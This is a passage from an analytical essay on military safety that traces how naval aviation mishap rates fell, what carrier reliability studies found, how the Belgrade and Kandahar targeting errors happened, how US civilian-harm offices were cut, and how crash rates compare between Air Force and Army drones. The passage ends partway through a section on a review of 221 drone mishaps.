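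Flight Safety Australia compares the 776 with seven aircraft destroyed in 2015, a fall of 99 percent. These totals exaggerate the improvement, because the Navy and Marines used to fly much more. The 1956 aircraft losses and mishap rate in *Aviation3750*, a 2006 safety guide from the Naval Safety Center, imply at least 1.7 million flight hours that year. The fiscal 2025 figures from the center's successor, Naval Safety Command (2026), imply fewer than a million.

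Rates per flight hour correct for this. Two press reports fill in the middle of the series: The Christian Science Monitor's *How US Navy tries to stem air crash rate* and Navy Times' *Navy safety boss grapples with 14 spike in aviation mishaps* (2015), which the website HRANA republished.

| Period | Mishaps per 100,000 flight hours | Losses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Well above 50 | 776 aircraft, 535 crew | Rubel |
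| 1956 | 33.48 | 574 aircraft, 406 deaths | Naval Safety Center |
| 1979 | 6.5 | Not given | The Christian Science Monitor |
| 1980–2000 | 2.55 | 822 Class A mishaps, 665 deaths | HRANA |
| 2006, to about October | 1.83 | Not given | Naval Safety Center |
| Fiscal 2014 | 1.69 | 14 Class A mishaps | HRANA |
| Fiscal 2025 | 1.46 | 11 Class A mishaps | Naval Safety Command |

These rates are only roughly comparable. In the 1950s the Navy graded accidents by how badly the aircraft was damaged, but it now grades them by cost and injury. In 2014 a Class A mishap meant one that killed or permanently disabled someone or did at least $2 million of damage. Some rows cover only the Navy, while others include the Marines. Changes in definition may explain part of the drop between 1979 and the average for the next two decades, but they could hardly explain a fall from above 50 to below two.

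The rate in recent years is also noisy, because a few crashes can change it substantially. It rose from 0.48 in fiscal 2013 to 1.69 in fiscal 2014.

### Separating organization from engineering

The Navy changed its equipment and its organization at almost the same time.

| Change | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Central safety office | 1951, renamed the Naval Aviation Safety Center in 1955 | Collect accident reports and spread their lessons |
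| Angled deck | Trials in 1952, first ship in 1953 | Let a pilot who misses the wires fly off and try again |
| Mirror landing system, later the Fresnel lens | First landing in August 1955, routine by 1957 | Show pilots by a light whether they are too high or too low |
| Replacement training squadrons | Late 1950s | Teach new pilots the aircraft they will fly in the fleet |
| NATOPS, the Navy's standard flight procedures | 1961 | Give every crew of an aircraft type the same manual |

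On a straight deck, a plane that missed the arresting wires ran on toward the aircraft parked ahead. An angled deck points the landing strip off to one side, away from those aircraft. HistoryCentral records that Navy pilots tested the design aboard the carrier Midway with jets and propeller planes. The main program to modernize the carriers ended between 1954 and 1959, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *United States Naval Aviation 1910–1995*.

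The organizational changes owed much to Captain James Flatley, a war hero who ran the safety office and wrote a highly critical report on naval aviation in 1953. The Navy's first safety office had 25 people, while the Air Force's had 525. After Flatley's report, the Navy trained squadron safety officers, improved its accident investigations and published a magazine about accidents and near misses. Many aviators disliked the new procedures. As late as 1961, Naval Aviation News was responding to fears that standard methods would stop pilots from thinking for themselves in an emergency.

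The accident rate first dropped sharply between 1954 and 1956, falling by at least a third if Rubel and the Naval Safety Center counted accidents the same way. NATOPS did not exist yet and the mirror landing system was new, so neither can explain much of the drop. The timing fits both Flatley's reforms and the first angled decks.

Organizational changes are a more plausible explanation for the next drop. *Six Amazing Years* (Dunn, 2011) notes that the Navy more than halved its major-mishap rate from 1958 to 1963 while flying some of the most challenging new aircraft in its history, so easier planes cannot be the reason. The new training squadrons and, toward the end of the period, NATOPS could explain the drop, but more of the fleet also had angled decks and mirrors by then. Dunn does not settle on one cause. A passage from his later book, quoted on the U.S. Naval Institute's *Gear Up, Mishaps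 Down* page, lists better leadership, selection, medicine, maintenance and aircraft, along with every change in the table except the safety office.

The angled deck and the mirror cannot account for the whole decline, because the overall rate includes accidents they could not have prevented, such as a student's crash near a training base. Better aircraft could account for much more of it, since they affect every flight. The F-8 Crusader, a fighter that entered service in 1957, was notoriously hard to fly. The Navy bought 1,261 of them, and 1,106 had been in mishaps by the time it retired the type. (Rubel writes as if all of these were destroyed, but a plane can survive a mishap.) Rubel thinks the Navy did not fully master jets until it had the F/A-18, which arrived in 1983.

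The causes of accidents do not clearly separate the two explanations. The Naval Safety Center says that human error accounted for about 80 percent of mishaps throughout the 50 years to 2006. At that share, mishaps involving human error fell from about 27 per 100,000 hours in 1956 to 1.5 in 2006, and the rest fell from about 7 to 0.4, so both fell by roughly 95 percent. The first decline cannot be credited only to training, or the second only to engineering, because a more stable aircraft makes a pilot's mistakes less likely to cause an accident, and a better-trained mechanic prevents engine failures. Investigators in 1956 also named one primary cause for each accident, which they no longer do.

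Comparison with the Air Force has a similar weakness. The Air Force also flew jets, built a much larger safety organization sooner and had fewer accidents per hour than the Navy until the late 1980s. But its pilots landed on long, fixed runways, so its lower accident rate may partly reflect easier landings. The later improvement was also not limited to carriers. GAO's *Military Aircraft Safety* found that the Class A accident rate for all the services combined fell from about 4.3 in 1975 to 1.5 in 1995.

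The engineering and organizational changes depended on each other. By September 1955 the Navy's safety center had received more than 400 anonymous reports of near misses. One described a small explosion in a pilot's oxygen mask. People had blamed earlier explosions of this kind on poor maintenance. An investigation prompted by the report found that a contractor's modification let crews connect a plug the wrong way, and the Navy issued a fix. The fix was technical, but the Navy found the fault because a pilot could admit to a close call without hurting his career. The dates support the view that organization mattered a great deal, but they are not enough to estimate its share of the improvement.

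### What researchers saw on deck

In 1984, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began studying organizations that did hazardous work with few accidents. La Porte was a political scientist who had flown for the Marines, Roberts a psychologist and Rochlin a physicist. They followed two carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, under four captains, from training off California across the Pacific to the South China Sea. Roberts also watched the first sea trials of a third, the Theodore Roosevelt. They compared what they saw with air traffic control and a power company's grid.

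Rochlin and colleagues were puzzled that the carriers did well with crews who should have done badly. Air traffic control and the power company relied on long experience and stable teams. But on a carrier, many of the crew were about 20 years old, half the officers left each year, and almost the whole crew changed every 40 months. Rochlin and colleagues credited the carriers' performance to several habits.

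Carrier aviation became safer partly through constant training. Nearly everyone aboard was learning one job while teaching another, and long-serving chief petty officers carried knowledge from ship to ship. Researchers who studied the crews came to think that even turnover helped, because newcomers questioned routines and kept the crew from growing complacent. Written rules mattered less than an outsider might expect. The researchers called NATOPS and similar manuals "the book of historical errors" because they covered what to avoid but not how to make the whole ship work.

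Authority on deck also depended less on rank than the Navy's formal hierarchy suggests. Officers planned the next day's flying largely by arguing with one another, and seldom needed an order from above to settle it. Once flying began, even the most junior sailors on deck had a duty to stop flights if they saw a danger, without waiting for whoever was in charge. Superiors might criticize the decision later, but they did not punish sailors for being wrong.

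Redundancy is easiest to see in the arresting gear, the wires that stop a landing plane. The crew has to set each of the gear's four engines for the weight and speed of every incoming aircraft. A setting that is too heavy can tear out the plane's tailhook, and one that is too light can let the plane roll off the deck. Separate teams set the engines by hand, and as many as a dozen people around the ship might be listening for a mistake. By April 1987, when the Enterprise made its 250,000th arrested landing, its crews had made about a million settings, and no recorded error had cost an aircraft.

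Zero errors in a million settings is strong evidence that errors are rare, but by the usual statistical standard the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million. The researchers estimated a rate of one in a million, relying on the memories of experienced crew members, who thought there had been six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in 20 years. The Navy also kept no record of wrong settings that someone caught in time, so nobody knows how many accidents the extra listeners prevented.

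### How far the carrier findings travel

The researchers picked these organizations because they already seemed to succeed. If a badly run carrier also had talkative crews and constant training, those habits would not explain the good record. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticize both high reliability research and normal accident theory.

The study contains two rough comparisons that partly answer this objection. One carrier lost two weeks of training to save money and had to finish training during a demanding exercise. The crew got through it, but the researchers judged that the risks were visibly higher. The new Theodore Roosevelt had modern equipment, but its crew had never worked together on it and could not park aircraft efficiently. This was partly a design problem, because the planning model stood at right angles to the real deck and blocked the handling officer's view of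 it. These are observations of single ships without accident counts, but they suggest that a crew's training and experience working together matter. The Navy's 1954 safety record offers a third comparison. It was much worse than anything in the study, though the Navy's equipment was worse then too.

Success on the flight deck also may not extend to the rest of the organization. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original research covered particular units, and that flight operations are only one of a carrier's tasks. The Enterprise ran aground off San Diego in the 1980s. Rochlin and colleagues thought the accident might be partly due to an exercise that combined two usually held separately. Roberts suggested that the navigation bridge, which was run more formally, would benefit from the flight deck's rule about speaking up.

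Another objection is that the team watched peacetime flying. The team accepts that war shifts the balance from safety toward effectiveness, and describes a "can-do" Navy that is slow to admit it is not ready. For more recent fighting, Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight* reports that several of the accidents in fiscal 2025 happened during combat operations from the carrier Truman. The Navy's mishap rate for crewed aircraft that year was 1.46, against a ten-year average of 1.00, and was a long-time high (Everstine, 2025, *U.S. Navy's Critical Flight Mishap Rate Highest In 11 Years*). But with so few accidents, chance alone would produce a year at least that bad about one time in seven. Combat may have raised the rate, though it stayed far below the level of the 1950s.

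A stronger objection to high reliability theory is that the Navy learned to fly safely through many fatal accidents. From 1949 to 1988 the Navy and Marines lost almost 12,000 aircraft and more than 8,500 aircrew, mostly to accidents. A defender of the theory can reply that later crews inherit the lessons without repeating the accidents, as the sailors of the 1980s did. Rochlin and colleagues doubted that one navy could inherit them from another. They expected the Soviet Union, which was then fitting out a large carrier, to lose lives and need several training cycles of two or three years each before it approached Western rates of flying. The nuclear-powered carrier they had in mind was never finished, so this remains a forecast.

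An autonomous weapon that a military rarely fires would lack most of what made this learning possible. Its crew may never see what it hit, and copies running the same software cannot catch one another's errors as a dozen listeners can. The crew would also lack:

- **Repetition.** A carrier made 8,000 to 10,000 arrested landings in one deployment. A crew that has launched a munition 30 times without hitting a wrong target can rule out only error rates above about one in ten.
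- **Time to intervene.** A sailor can halt flying and an officer can wave off a landing, but neither helps once a weapon is out of contact.
- **Experienced hands.** Chief petty officers learned their trade over years of flying. A weapon that stays in storage produces no such people, and its software may change before anyone becomes expert in it.

Exercises and simulators can supply some of the missing practice, and the crew of an air-defence system can track friendly aircraft every day without firing. But such practice reveals only the errors that its designers thought to include or that happen to arise in peacetime. When simulators for the officers who guide carrier landings were new, Rochlin and colleagues considered them useful but no substitute for experience where a landing had to be judged by eye.

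## Precision-guided munitions and wrong targets

Carrier crews see most of their mistakes as they happen. Guided bombs introduced a mistake that is much harder to notice, in which the weapon works perfectly but destroys the wrong target.

The Joint Direct Attack Munition, or JDAM, is an ordinary bomb with a tail kit that steers it by satellite to a set of coordinates. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why 'smart' bombs don't end friendly fire*, it should land within 13 meters of its target and had worked in 95 percent of drops by December 2001. Satellite guidance removed most of the error that wind and poor aim cause in unguided bombs, but it could not correct wrong coordinates, which come from analysts, mapmakers and controllers on the ground. After the worst such error of the 1999 Kosovo war, Porter Goss, who chaired the House intelligence committee, asked whether smart bombs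 without good intelligence are really "dumb bombs".

A JDAM is not autonomous, but an autonomous weapon could fail in much the same way, because people still have to tell it what to look for, where to search and which sites to avoid.

### How the embassy in Belgrade passed every check

On May 7, 1999, an American B-2 bomber dropped five JDAM guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring 20 staff. Planners had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency about 300 meters away. That distance is about 23 times the bomb's expected error, too far for inaccuracy to explain the strike, so a perfectly accurate bomb would also have hit the embassy.

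Pickering (1999), a US under secretary of state, explained the mistake in detail to the Chinese government in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, and Tenet (1999), the director of the CIA, explained it in detail to Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*.

The CIA had the target agency's street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but the bombs needed coordinates, and none of the three maps on hand showed the building. An intelligence officer therefore estimated its position from two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile to the east, whose addresses were known. The officer drew parallel lines from these buildings to Bulevar Umetnosti and used their street numbers to estimate where number 2 was, assuming that parallel streets were numbered alike. They were not, so the officer located the embassy instead. The US military teaches this technique for finding the rough position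 of a distant object on land, but it is not precise enough for bombing.

| Check | What reviewers did | Why they missed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Three CIA meetings | Reviewed the proposed target | Nobody explained or questioned how the officer had found the building |
| Satellite images | Looked for signs of a protected site | The embassy had no flags or seals visible from above |
| "No-hit" list | Searched for embassies, hospitals and schools nearby | The list placed the embassy at its pre-1996 address, four miles away |
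| European Command | Compared the target's coordinates with a database | A mapping analyst had entered the same coordinates in the database |
| Pentagon | Reviewed the target and the risk to nearby buildings | The file gave no warning that the location was uncertain |

These checks were much weaker than they looked because they relied on the same information. Suppose three reviewers each miss one bad target in ten. If they work independently, all three will miss only one bad target in 1,000. If they all rely on the same database, all three may miss one in ten. On the aircraft carriers, by contrast, each listener could hear a wrong arresting-gear setting directly. Pickering adds that people had come to trust the procedure because so many earlier locations had been correct.

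One intelligence officer, who had nothing to do with the target, remembered that the procurement agency was a block away and telephoned the task force in Naples on May 4 to raise the discrepancy. The officer found supporting information that evening but did not pass it on before leaving for a training course. On returning on May 7, the officer learned that the bombing was set for that night and called Naples again, but the bomber was already on its way. People in Europe later said they had understood the officer to mean that the building, though not the agency's headquarters, still belonged to the agency and was a legitimate target.

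Tenet concluded that a target file should state how its author located the building and how confident the author is. Such a rule would probably have exposed the error at the first CIA meeting, and proper training in locating targets for aircraft might have prevented it. A correct no-hit list would also have stopped this strike, and the embassy's new address was in the phone book. But such a list catches an error only when the mistaken target is on it. If the house numbers had led to an ordinary office block, an accurate list of embassies would not have protected the people inside.

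The case fits the idea that organizations have accidents when they do something they are not prepared for. The CIA did not normally assemble target files by itself and had no written guidelines for it. The Independent reported that the embassy was the only target the agency nominated during the war. Tenet said NATO struck many hundreds of other targets with very few errors. The contrast is striking, although one nomination is too few to give an error rate.

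Wartime haste explains less of the error, since the target spent about three weeks in review and Tenet refused to blame time pressure or stretched resources. He did say that intelligence agencies had for years moved people from the dull work of updating databases to current operations. War and crisis may therefore have contributed by weakening database maintenance well before anyone chose this target.

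Chinese officials called Pickering's explanation "unconvincing", according to CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing*. Wikipedia's *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade* says that the newspapers The Observer and Politiken concluded in October 1999 that the bombing was deliberate. If they were right, the case is not evidence about faulty checks. The official account comes from an interested party, but it is more credible than a bland denial because it is specific and embarrasses the agencies that supplied it.

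### The battery change near Kandahar

On December 5, 2001, American Green Berets and their Afghan allies were holding a village near Kandahar with Hamid Karzai, who was named Afghanistan's interim leader that day. An Air Force controller called in a B-52 against Taliban fighters across the river, and a 2,000-pound JDAM landed on the Americans and their allies instead. Loeb (2002), in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, reconstructed the error from a senior defense official's account:

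1. The controller used a GPS receiver to calculate the Taliban position in minutes and seconds for a Navy F/A-18.
2. The B-52 crew needed the position in decimal degrees, so the controller calculated it again and recorded the result.
3. The receiver's battery died, and the controller put in a new one.
4. The receiver came back on showing its own location, as its makers had programmed it to do.
5. The controller, who did not know about this default, gave that location to the bomber.

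The bomb killed three American soldiers and, according to Loeb, five Afghans. The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* puts the number of Afghan dead at about 25, citing Afghan officials and American military sources. A Central Command spokesman did not dispute the higher figure and said, "We do not have good numbers."

Any of several precautions could have prevented the accident. A controller who had practiced changing the battery would have known to enter the target again. The controller would also have caught the error if required to compare the screen with the recorded coordinates before giving the crew the target, and the bomber crew would have caught it if required to compare every target with the position of friendly troops. The simplest design fix would have been for the receiver to restart with a blank screen or a clear warning that it was showing its own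 position.

The defense official blamed training and said that the controller had not violated a procedure. That description is fair, but it understates the designers' responsibility. A better screen would protect everyone who uses the device, including controllers who missed the training or forget it under the stress of battle. Ding would count the receiver among the confusing controls that result when designers hear too little from operators. Reports also differ on how well trained the controller was. Loeb calls him a combat controller, but the Los Angeles Times says he belonged to a type of air-control team whose training was one level lower.

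In a similar accident in June 2014, an American B-1B bomber killed five American soldiers and one Afghan in eastern Afghanistan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Poor Communications, JTAC’s Mistake Led to Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the controller on the ground had misunderstood what the bomber's targeting equipment could do. Someone who knows how to call in aircraft may still not know what a particular aircraft's equipment can do.

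In *Air-to-Ground Fratricide Reduction Technology*, Larkin, an Air Force major, criticizes the Pentagon for entering the wars of 2001 and 2003 with essentially the same ineffective protection against friendly fire from the air that it had in 1991. Larkin expected newer systems to work best when a controller on the ground identified the target, and less well when aircraft had to identify it themselves. An autonomous weapon is closer to the second case.

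### Similar bombs in different hands

A better test of organizational capacity would compare militaries that use similar bombs. The Saudi-led coalition that began bombing Yemen's Houthi movement in 2015 flew Western-made jets and dropped many Western-made guided bombs, but it had much less experience running a large air campaign than the United States.

The Saudi-led coalition's best-documented error came on October 8, 2016, when its aircraft bombed a funeral hall in Sanaa and killed about 140 people. The coalition's own investigators said that a party linked to the Yemeni military's general staff had wrongly reported a gathering of armed Houthi leaders and insisted on an immediate attack. An air operations center in Yemen then ordered the strike without approval from coalition command and without taking the required precautions. Human rights groups have questioned the investigators' independence.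 If their account is right, the strike depended on one unverified location, as did the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but the operations center skipped the kind of reviews that officials had carried out unsuccessfully before the Belgrade strike.

The casualty totals are much harder to interpret, because the sources count deaths and attacks differently. The Yemen Data Project, a monitoring group, counted nearly 9,000 civilian deaths in about 25,000 coalition air raids, or roughly 36 per 100 raids. The American-led coalition against the Islamic State acknowledged about 1,400 civilian deaths in some 35,000 strikes in Iraq and Syria, or four per 100, a ninth of the Yemen rate. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, estimated that the same campaign killed at least 8,000 civilians, or 23 per 100 strikes. Using that estimate instead of the coalition's own count removes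 most of the gap. The rates also use different units, since one raid can include several strikes.

Other differences between the two coalitions matter. Both bombed cities, but the fighting in Mosul and Raqqa was house to house, with many civilians trapped nearby. The coalitions also had different rules on acceptable civilian deaths and different sources on the ground. Critics of the Saudi-led campaign also accuse it of attacking markets, farms and water supplies on purpose. Better maps would not prevent deliberate strikes like these, which are misuse rather than targeting errors.

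Large targeting staffs did not prevent Western disasters. ProPublica's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026) describes how an American gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for over an hour in 2015, killing 42 people. Military investigators blamed human and technical errors. In one week of March 2017, American strikes in Iraq and Syria killed about 190 civilians in three incidents. The RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Pentagon, found that commanders in the battle for Raqqa too often had incomplete information about conditions on the ground, dismissed reports of civilian deaths and failed to learn from bad strikes.

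In the spring of 2025 the United States fought its own air campaign against the Houthis. According to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), the campaign killed 153 civilians and wounded 243, and two strikes caused most of the deaths. This is a closer comparison with the Saudi-led campaign because the enemy and the country were the same, but it cannot isolate the effect of capacity because American leaders had by then begun to loosen the rules and cut the staff who worked on civilian harm.

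### What the American civilian-harm offices did

Those staff belonged to the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response program. It grew out of a review that Defense Secretary James Mattis ordered after the strikes of 2017, and it gained urgency in August 2021, when an American missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine relatives. The Pentagon published an action plan a year later, with 11 objectives and 133 actions.

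Much of the plan addressed the kinds of failure that led to the Belgrade bombing. Advisers in the regional commands were to map where civilians lived and worked and keep lists of forbidden targets up to date. "Red teams" independent of the planners were to challenge target identifications. The Joint Special Operations Command trained its people to recognize cognitive bias. After a bad strike, investigators were to find the cause and use their findings in training. A common database was to replace scattered records, and a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was to spread the lessons.

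The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that seven of the 11 objectives were mostly complete by February 2025. The Joint Staff had also revised eight doctrine manuals, including the one on targeting. Progress had been slow even with political support. At least 14 Pentagon organizations had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee did not say which office was responsible for each action until December 2024. The Joint Staff disputed some of these criticisms but, according to the inspector general, offered no additional evidence.

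Little is known about whether the program saved lives. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the center trained 212 people before the cuts, but that figure doesn't measure lives saved. Wes Bryant, who led the center's work on assessing civilian harm, told ProPublica that Admiral Frank Bradley of the special operations command reviewed past errors and ordered changes because of them. Bryant is well informed but also advocates for the program. Its critics say that the laws of war and existing targeting rules already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders hesitate.

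The most persuasive testimony comes from commanders who had nothing to gain politically. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked them in early 2025 how far to cut the program. Nine chose the mildest of three options, a 65 percent cut in staff, and two refused all three. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the "risk of target misidentification", but the Army's civilian leadership called the program redundant. Commanders may overrate an office that works for them, and none seems to have produced accident rates with and without it.

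### Cuts to staff and looser rules

Defense One reported that the program shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command had asked to keep at least nine of its 16 specialists and was left with one, though ProPublica says it refilled a handful of posts for the war with Iran. The center went from 40 people to nine during 2025, and officials told Turse that the Pentagon barred the remaining staff from investigating major incidents. The Army stopped paying for the database and for red-team instructors. The inspector general warned that the Pentagon might no longer comply with the civilian-harm policy that federal law requires it to have.

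There are signs of a partial reversal. In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed rebuilding the program with 70 full-time staff, but by early December there was no public sign that Hegseth had approved the proposal. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that in September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting on protecting civilians at NATO headquarters, part of an effort it had helped to found.

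Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026), in *From Promise to Peril*, argue that the retreat contributed to more civilian casualties. That is plausible. Early reports blamed outdated intelligence for the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, and the program's job included checking for outdated information. But officials also lowered the level of authority needed to approve lethal force, widened the categories of permitted targets and fired senior military lawyers, and the number of strikes rose. The cuts and the looser rules came too close together for anyone to separate their effects on civilian deaths.

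The available counts are of limited use. In Somalia, strikes rose from 21 in 2024 to at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term, while total reported deaths rose from 189 to as many as 359. Deaths per strike fell from nine to about three or fewer, but these figures combine fighters and civilians. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) gives the Pentagon's total for civilians killed worldwide in 2025 as 153, the same as the Pentagon's figure for Yemen alone. If both figures are reported correctly, the Pentagon acknowledged no civilian deaths in Somalia that year, although villagers there described a September strike that killed a respected clan elder.

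An earlier policy change suggests that looser targeting rules may increase civilian harm even without cuts to these offices. The Intercept (2025) notes that attacks and reported civilian casualties rose sharply in Somalia and Yemen after Trump relaxed targeting rules in his first term. The civilian-harm program did not yet exist, so its removal cannot have been the cause. Part of the rise in casualties must reflect the larger number of attacks.

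The Belgrade and Kandahar strikes are clearer evidence than the larger campaigns that organizational capacity affects targeting errors. According to the official accounts, nobody wanted to hit either target, and ordinary improvements in procedure, training or equipment would probably have prevented both strikes. In the larger campaigns, leaders who accept more civilian deaths may also spend less on preventing them, so low capacity can itself result from political tolerance. Separating the effects of capacity and tolerance would require comparing wrong targets per strike across commands that operate under the same rules but have different numbers of specialists. The American program might have allowed this comparison, but most of its commands had not recently carried out strikes, and the Army stopped funding the database before it came into use.

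## Crash rates of remotely piloted aircraft

Crashes of American military drones are easier to count than civilian deaths from air strikes, and the services record how many hours the drones fly. Remotely piloted aircraft have a longer accident record than most newer uncrewed systems, although they are not autonomous weapons. The Air Force and the Army staffed and designed their drones differently, so comparing their crash rates provides a rough test of whether training or engineering does more to prevent crashes.

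Most of the crash record concerns four aircraft. The Air Force used the Predator and then its larger successor, the Reaper, both of which can carry missiles. It also has the Global Hawk, a large high-altitude surveillance drone. The Army has the Gray Eagle, which is related to the Predator.

### How to read a mishap rate

A mishap rate is the number of accidents of a given severity per 100,000 flight hours. The cost threshold for Class A mishaps was $2 million in 2014 and is now $2.5 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*. If a new drone has 10 Class A mishaps in its first 50,000 hours, its rate is 20 per 100,000 hours.

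If a type of drone crashes 10 times in 50,000 flight hours, its crash rate is 20 per 100,000 hours. Crashes are partly a matter of luck, so the same type with the same crews might crash seven times in its next 50,000 hours, or 14. A true average of 4.8 crashes per 50,000 hours would produce 10 or more only 2.5 percent of the time, and a true average of 18.4 would produce 10 or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time. These limits give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 10 to 37 crashes per 100,000 hours. With 100 crashes in 500,000 hours, the rate would still be 20, but the interval would narrow to about 16 to 24.

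This method assumes that one crash does not make another more likely. The true range is wider if a shared software flaw can bring down several aircraft at once.

A single year's crash rate means very little for a small fleet. The U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center's *FY24 Aviation Annual Assessment* (2025) lists the Gray Eagle's Class A rate as 1.55 per 100,000 flight hours for fiscal 2024 and 10.19 for the start of fiscal 2025. Each rate is based on one crash, the first in 64,516 flight hours and the second in about 10,000.

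### Rates since 2011

The Air Force's drones crashed often when they were new. Air Force Times (2018) reported that their mishap rates then fell sharply as operators got more practice and the fleets flew more. By fiscal 2011, the combined mishap rate for the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk was 3.8, lower than the F-16's at the time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*.

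The table gives Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours. The counts for 2021 and 2023 come from *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025), and the rates for those years come from Air Force Times (2022, 2024).

| Fiscal year | Drones | Class A mishaps | Drone rate | Rate for the service's crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Air Force, all types | 13 | 3.8 | Not given |
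| 2016 | Air Force, all types | Not given | 3.58 | Not given |
| 2017 | Reaper | 4 | About 1.4 | Not given |
| 2021 | Air Force, all types | 6 | 1.96 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | Air Force, all types | 9 | 2.91 | 1.18 |
| 2024 | Gray Eagle | 1 | 1.55 | 1.90 |

In 2021 and 2023, the Air Force's drones had more than twice the mishap rate of its crewed aircraft. Over those two years, the drones had 15 mishaps in about 615,000 hours, or 2.4 per 100,000 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.4 to 4.0. The crewed rate was around 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The Army's Gray Eagle drone had a five-year average rate of 6.03, against 0.99 for the Army's crewed aircraft. The Gray Eagle appears to have been safer than the crewed aircraft in 2024, but that year was unusual. At its average rate, about four crashes would have been expected in 2024, and chance alone would produce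 a year with no more than one about a tenth of the time.

One Predator commander told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was unfair to call the drones crash-prone, because they flew about ten times as many hours as a typical wing of F-16s in combat. The extra hours explain why people heard about so many crashes, but not a high crash rate, which already takes hours into account. The commander's more convincing point was that the Predator's rate, then about 6.6, was falling faster than the F-16's had when that fighter was new.

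Officials and reporters have given different reasons for the decline. Air Force Times emphasized practice, while an engineer at the Air Force Safety Center credited "design and system re-engineering". Both may have contributed, and the crash rates alone cannot show how much each did, because the Predator's annual flight hours tripled between fiscal 2007 and 2011 while engineers were improving the aircraft. Longer flights may also have lowered the rate without improving safety. If much of the danger lies in takeoff and landing, aircraft that stay up longer will tend to have fewer crashes per hour. A Reaper that crashed in August 2025 had been on a 19-hour mission, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Accident Investigation*. A fighter flying two-hour sorties would have landed nine times in that period.

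Organizational decisions can contribute even to mechanical failures. On December 16, 2024, a Reaper crashed into the Mediterranean after losing the connection between its engine and propeller. The manufacturer thought that a retaining ring had most likely failed. Investigators could not confirm this without the wreckage, but they noted that the ring had a "history of excessive wear and failure". The ring was due for replacement after 3,000 flight hours and had flown only about half of them. If it did cause the crash, a stronger ring would have prevented it, but a maintenance schedule that took account of earlier failures might have prevented it too.

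### Landing by hand and landing automatically

For years, trained Air Force pilots, all of them officers, landed the Predator and Reaper by hand from a ground station, using a camera in the nose. The Army trained enlisted soldiers to operate the Gray Eagle, which can take off and land by itself. The Air Force should have had the lower crash rate if pilot training mattered most, and the Army should have had it if landing by hand was the main hazard.

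The Army's record was worse than the Air Force's. C4ISRNET (2018) counted 35 Class A mishaps among Gray Eagles from 2011 to 2017 and gave enough data to calculate the flight hours for four of those years. If the hours in the other three years were in the same range, the rate was about seven to nine per 100,000 flight hours, roughly double the Air Force's rate in 2011 or 2016. Automatic landing was therefore not enough to make the Gray Eagle as safe as the Air Force's drones.

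This does not show that the Air Force's training was better. At least 11 of the 35 mishaps appear to have come from engine trouble, which no landing system or pilot training would have prevented. The Gray Eagle was also newer, while the Air Force had been flying Predators since the 1990s. In 2011 the Air Force's drones flew around 340,000 hours and the Gray Eagle about 55,000, so the Air Force had many more chances to find faults. Major General Frank Tate, who oversaw aviation on the Army's staff, told C4ISRNET that mechanical failures are especially serious in drones because nobody is aboard to bring the aircraft down gently.

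The Air Force's Global Hawk also lands itself. It had one Class A mishap between fiscal 2012 and 2017, while the Reaper had four in 2017 alone. But the Global Hawk flew fewer hours and is far more expensive, so automatic landing may not be the reason for its good record.

The services also differ in how they learn from routine flights. An opinion piece published with the Army's annual assessment praises an Air Force program that analyzes data from about 22,000 flights a month, crewed and uncrewed, and alerts units when it finds a problem. The Army developed a similar program but stopped funding it in 2018, just before units were to receive it. According to the piece, the analysis could have saved three Apache helicopters. This is a real difference in organizational capacity, but nobody seems to have measured how such analysis affects drone crashes.

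The Reaper later gained automatic landing too, so the Air Force could run a cleaner test by comparing landing accidents per landing before and after the change among pilots with the same training. If the rate fell sharply, most of the improvement would be due to the design of the landing system.

### What investigators found in 221 mishaps

Accident reports can show more about causes than accident rates do. Anthony Tvaryanas and two colleagues reviewed 221 drone mishaps in the Air Force, Army, Navy and Marine Corps from 1994 through 2003. The Air Force completed the review in March 2005, and a journal published it in 2006. According to Aviation Today (2005), they counted accidents that caused more than $20,000 in damage, a far lower threshold than the one for Class A mishaps.

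They used a coding scheme called the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, or HFACS. It is based on the psychologist James Reason's idea that an accident usually needs failures at several levels of an organization. The scheme has four levels:

1. Unsafe acts, which include both mistakes and deliberate violations of rules.
2. Preconditions for those acts, such as fatigue, poor teamwork or a confusing display.
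3. Failures of supervision.
4. Organizational influences, such as a shortage of staff or badly written procedures.

One crash can have a code at every level. For example, a coder might find that an operator skipped a checklist step (level one) while using a badly laid-out console (level two), that no supervisor checked the work (level three), and that the unit had too few instructors to teach the step (level four).

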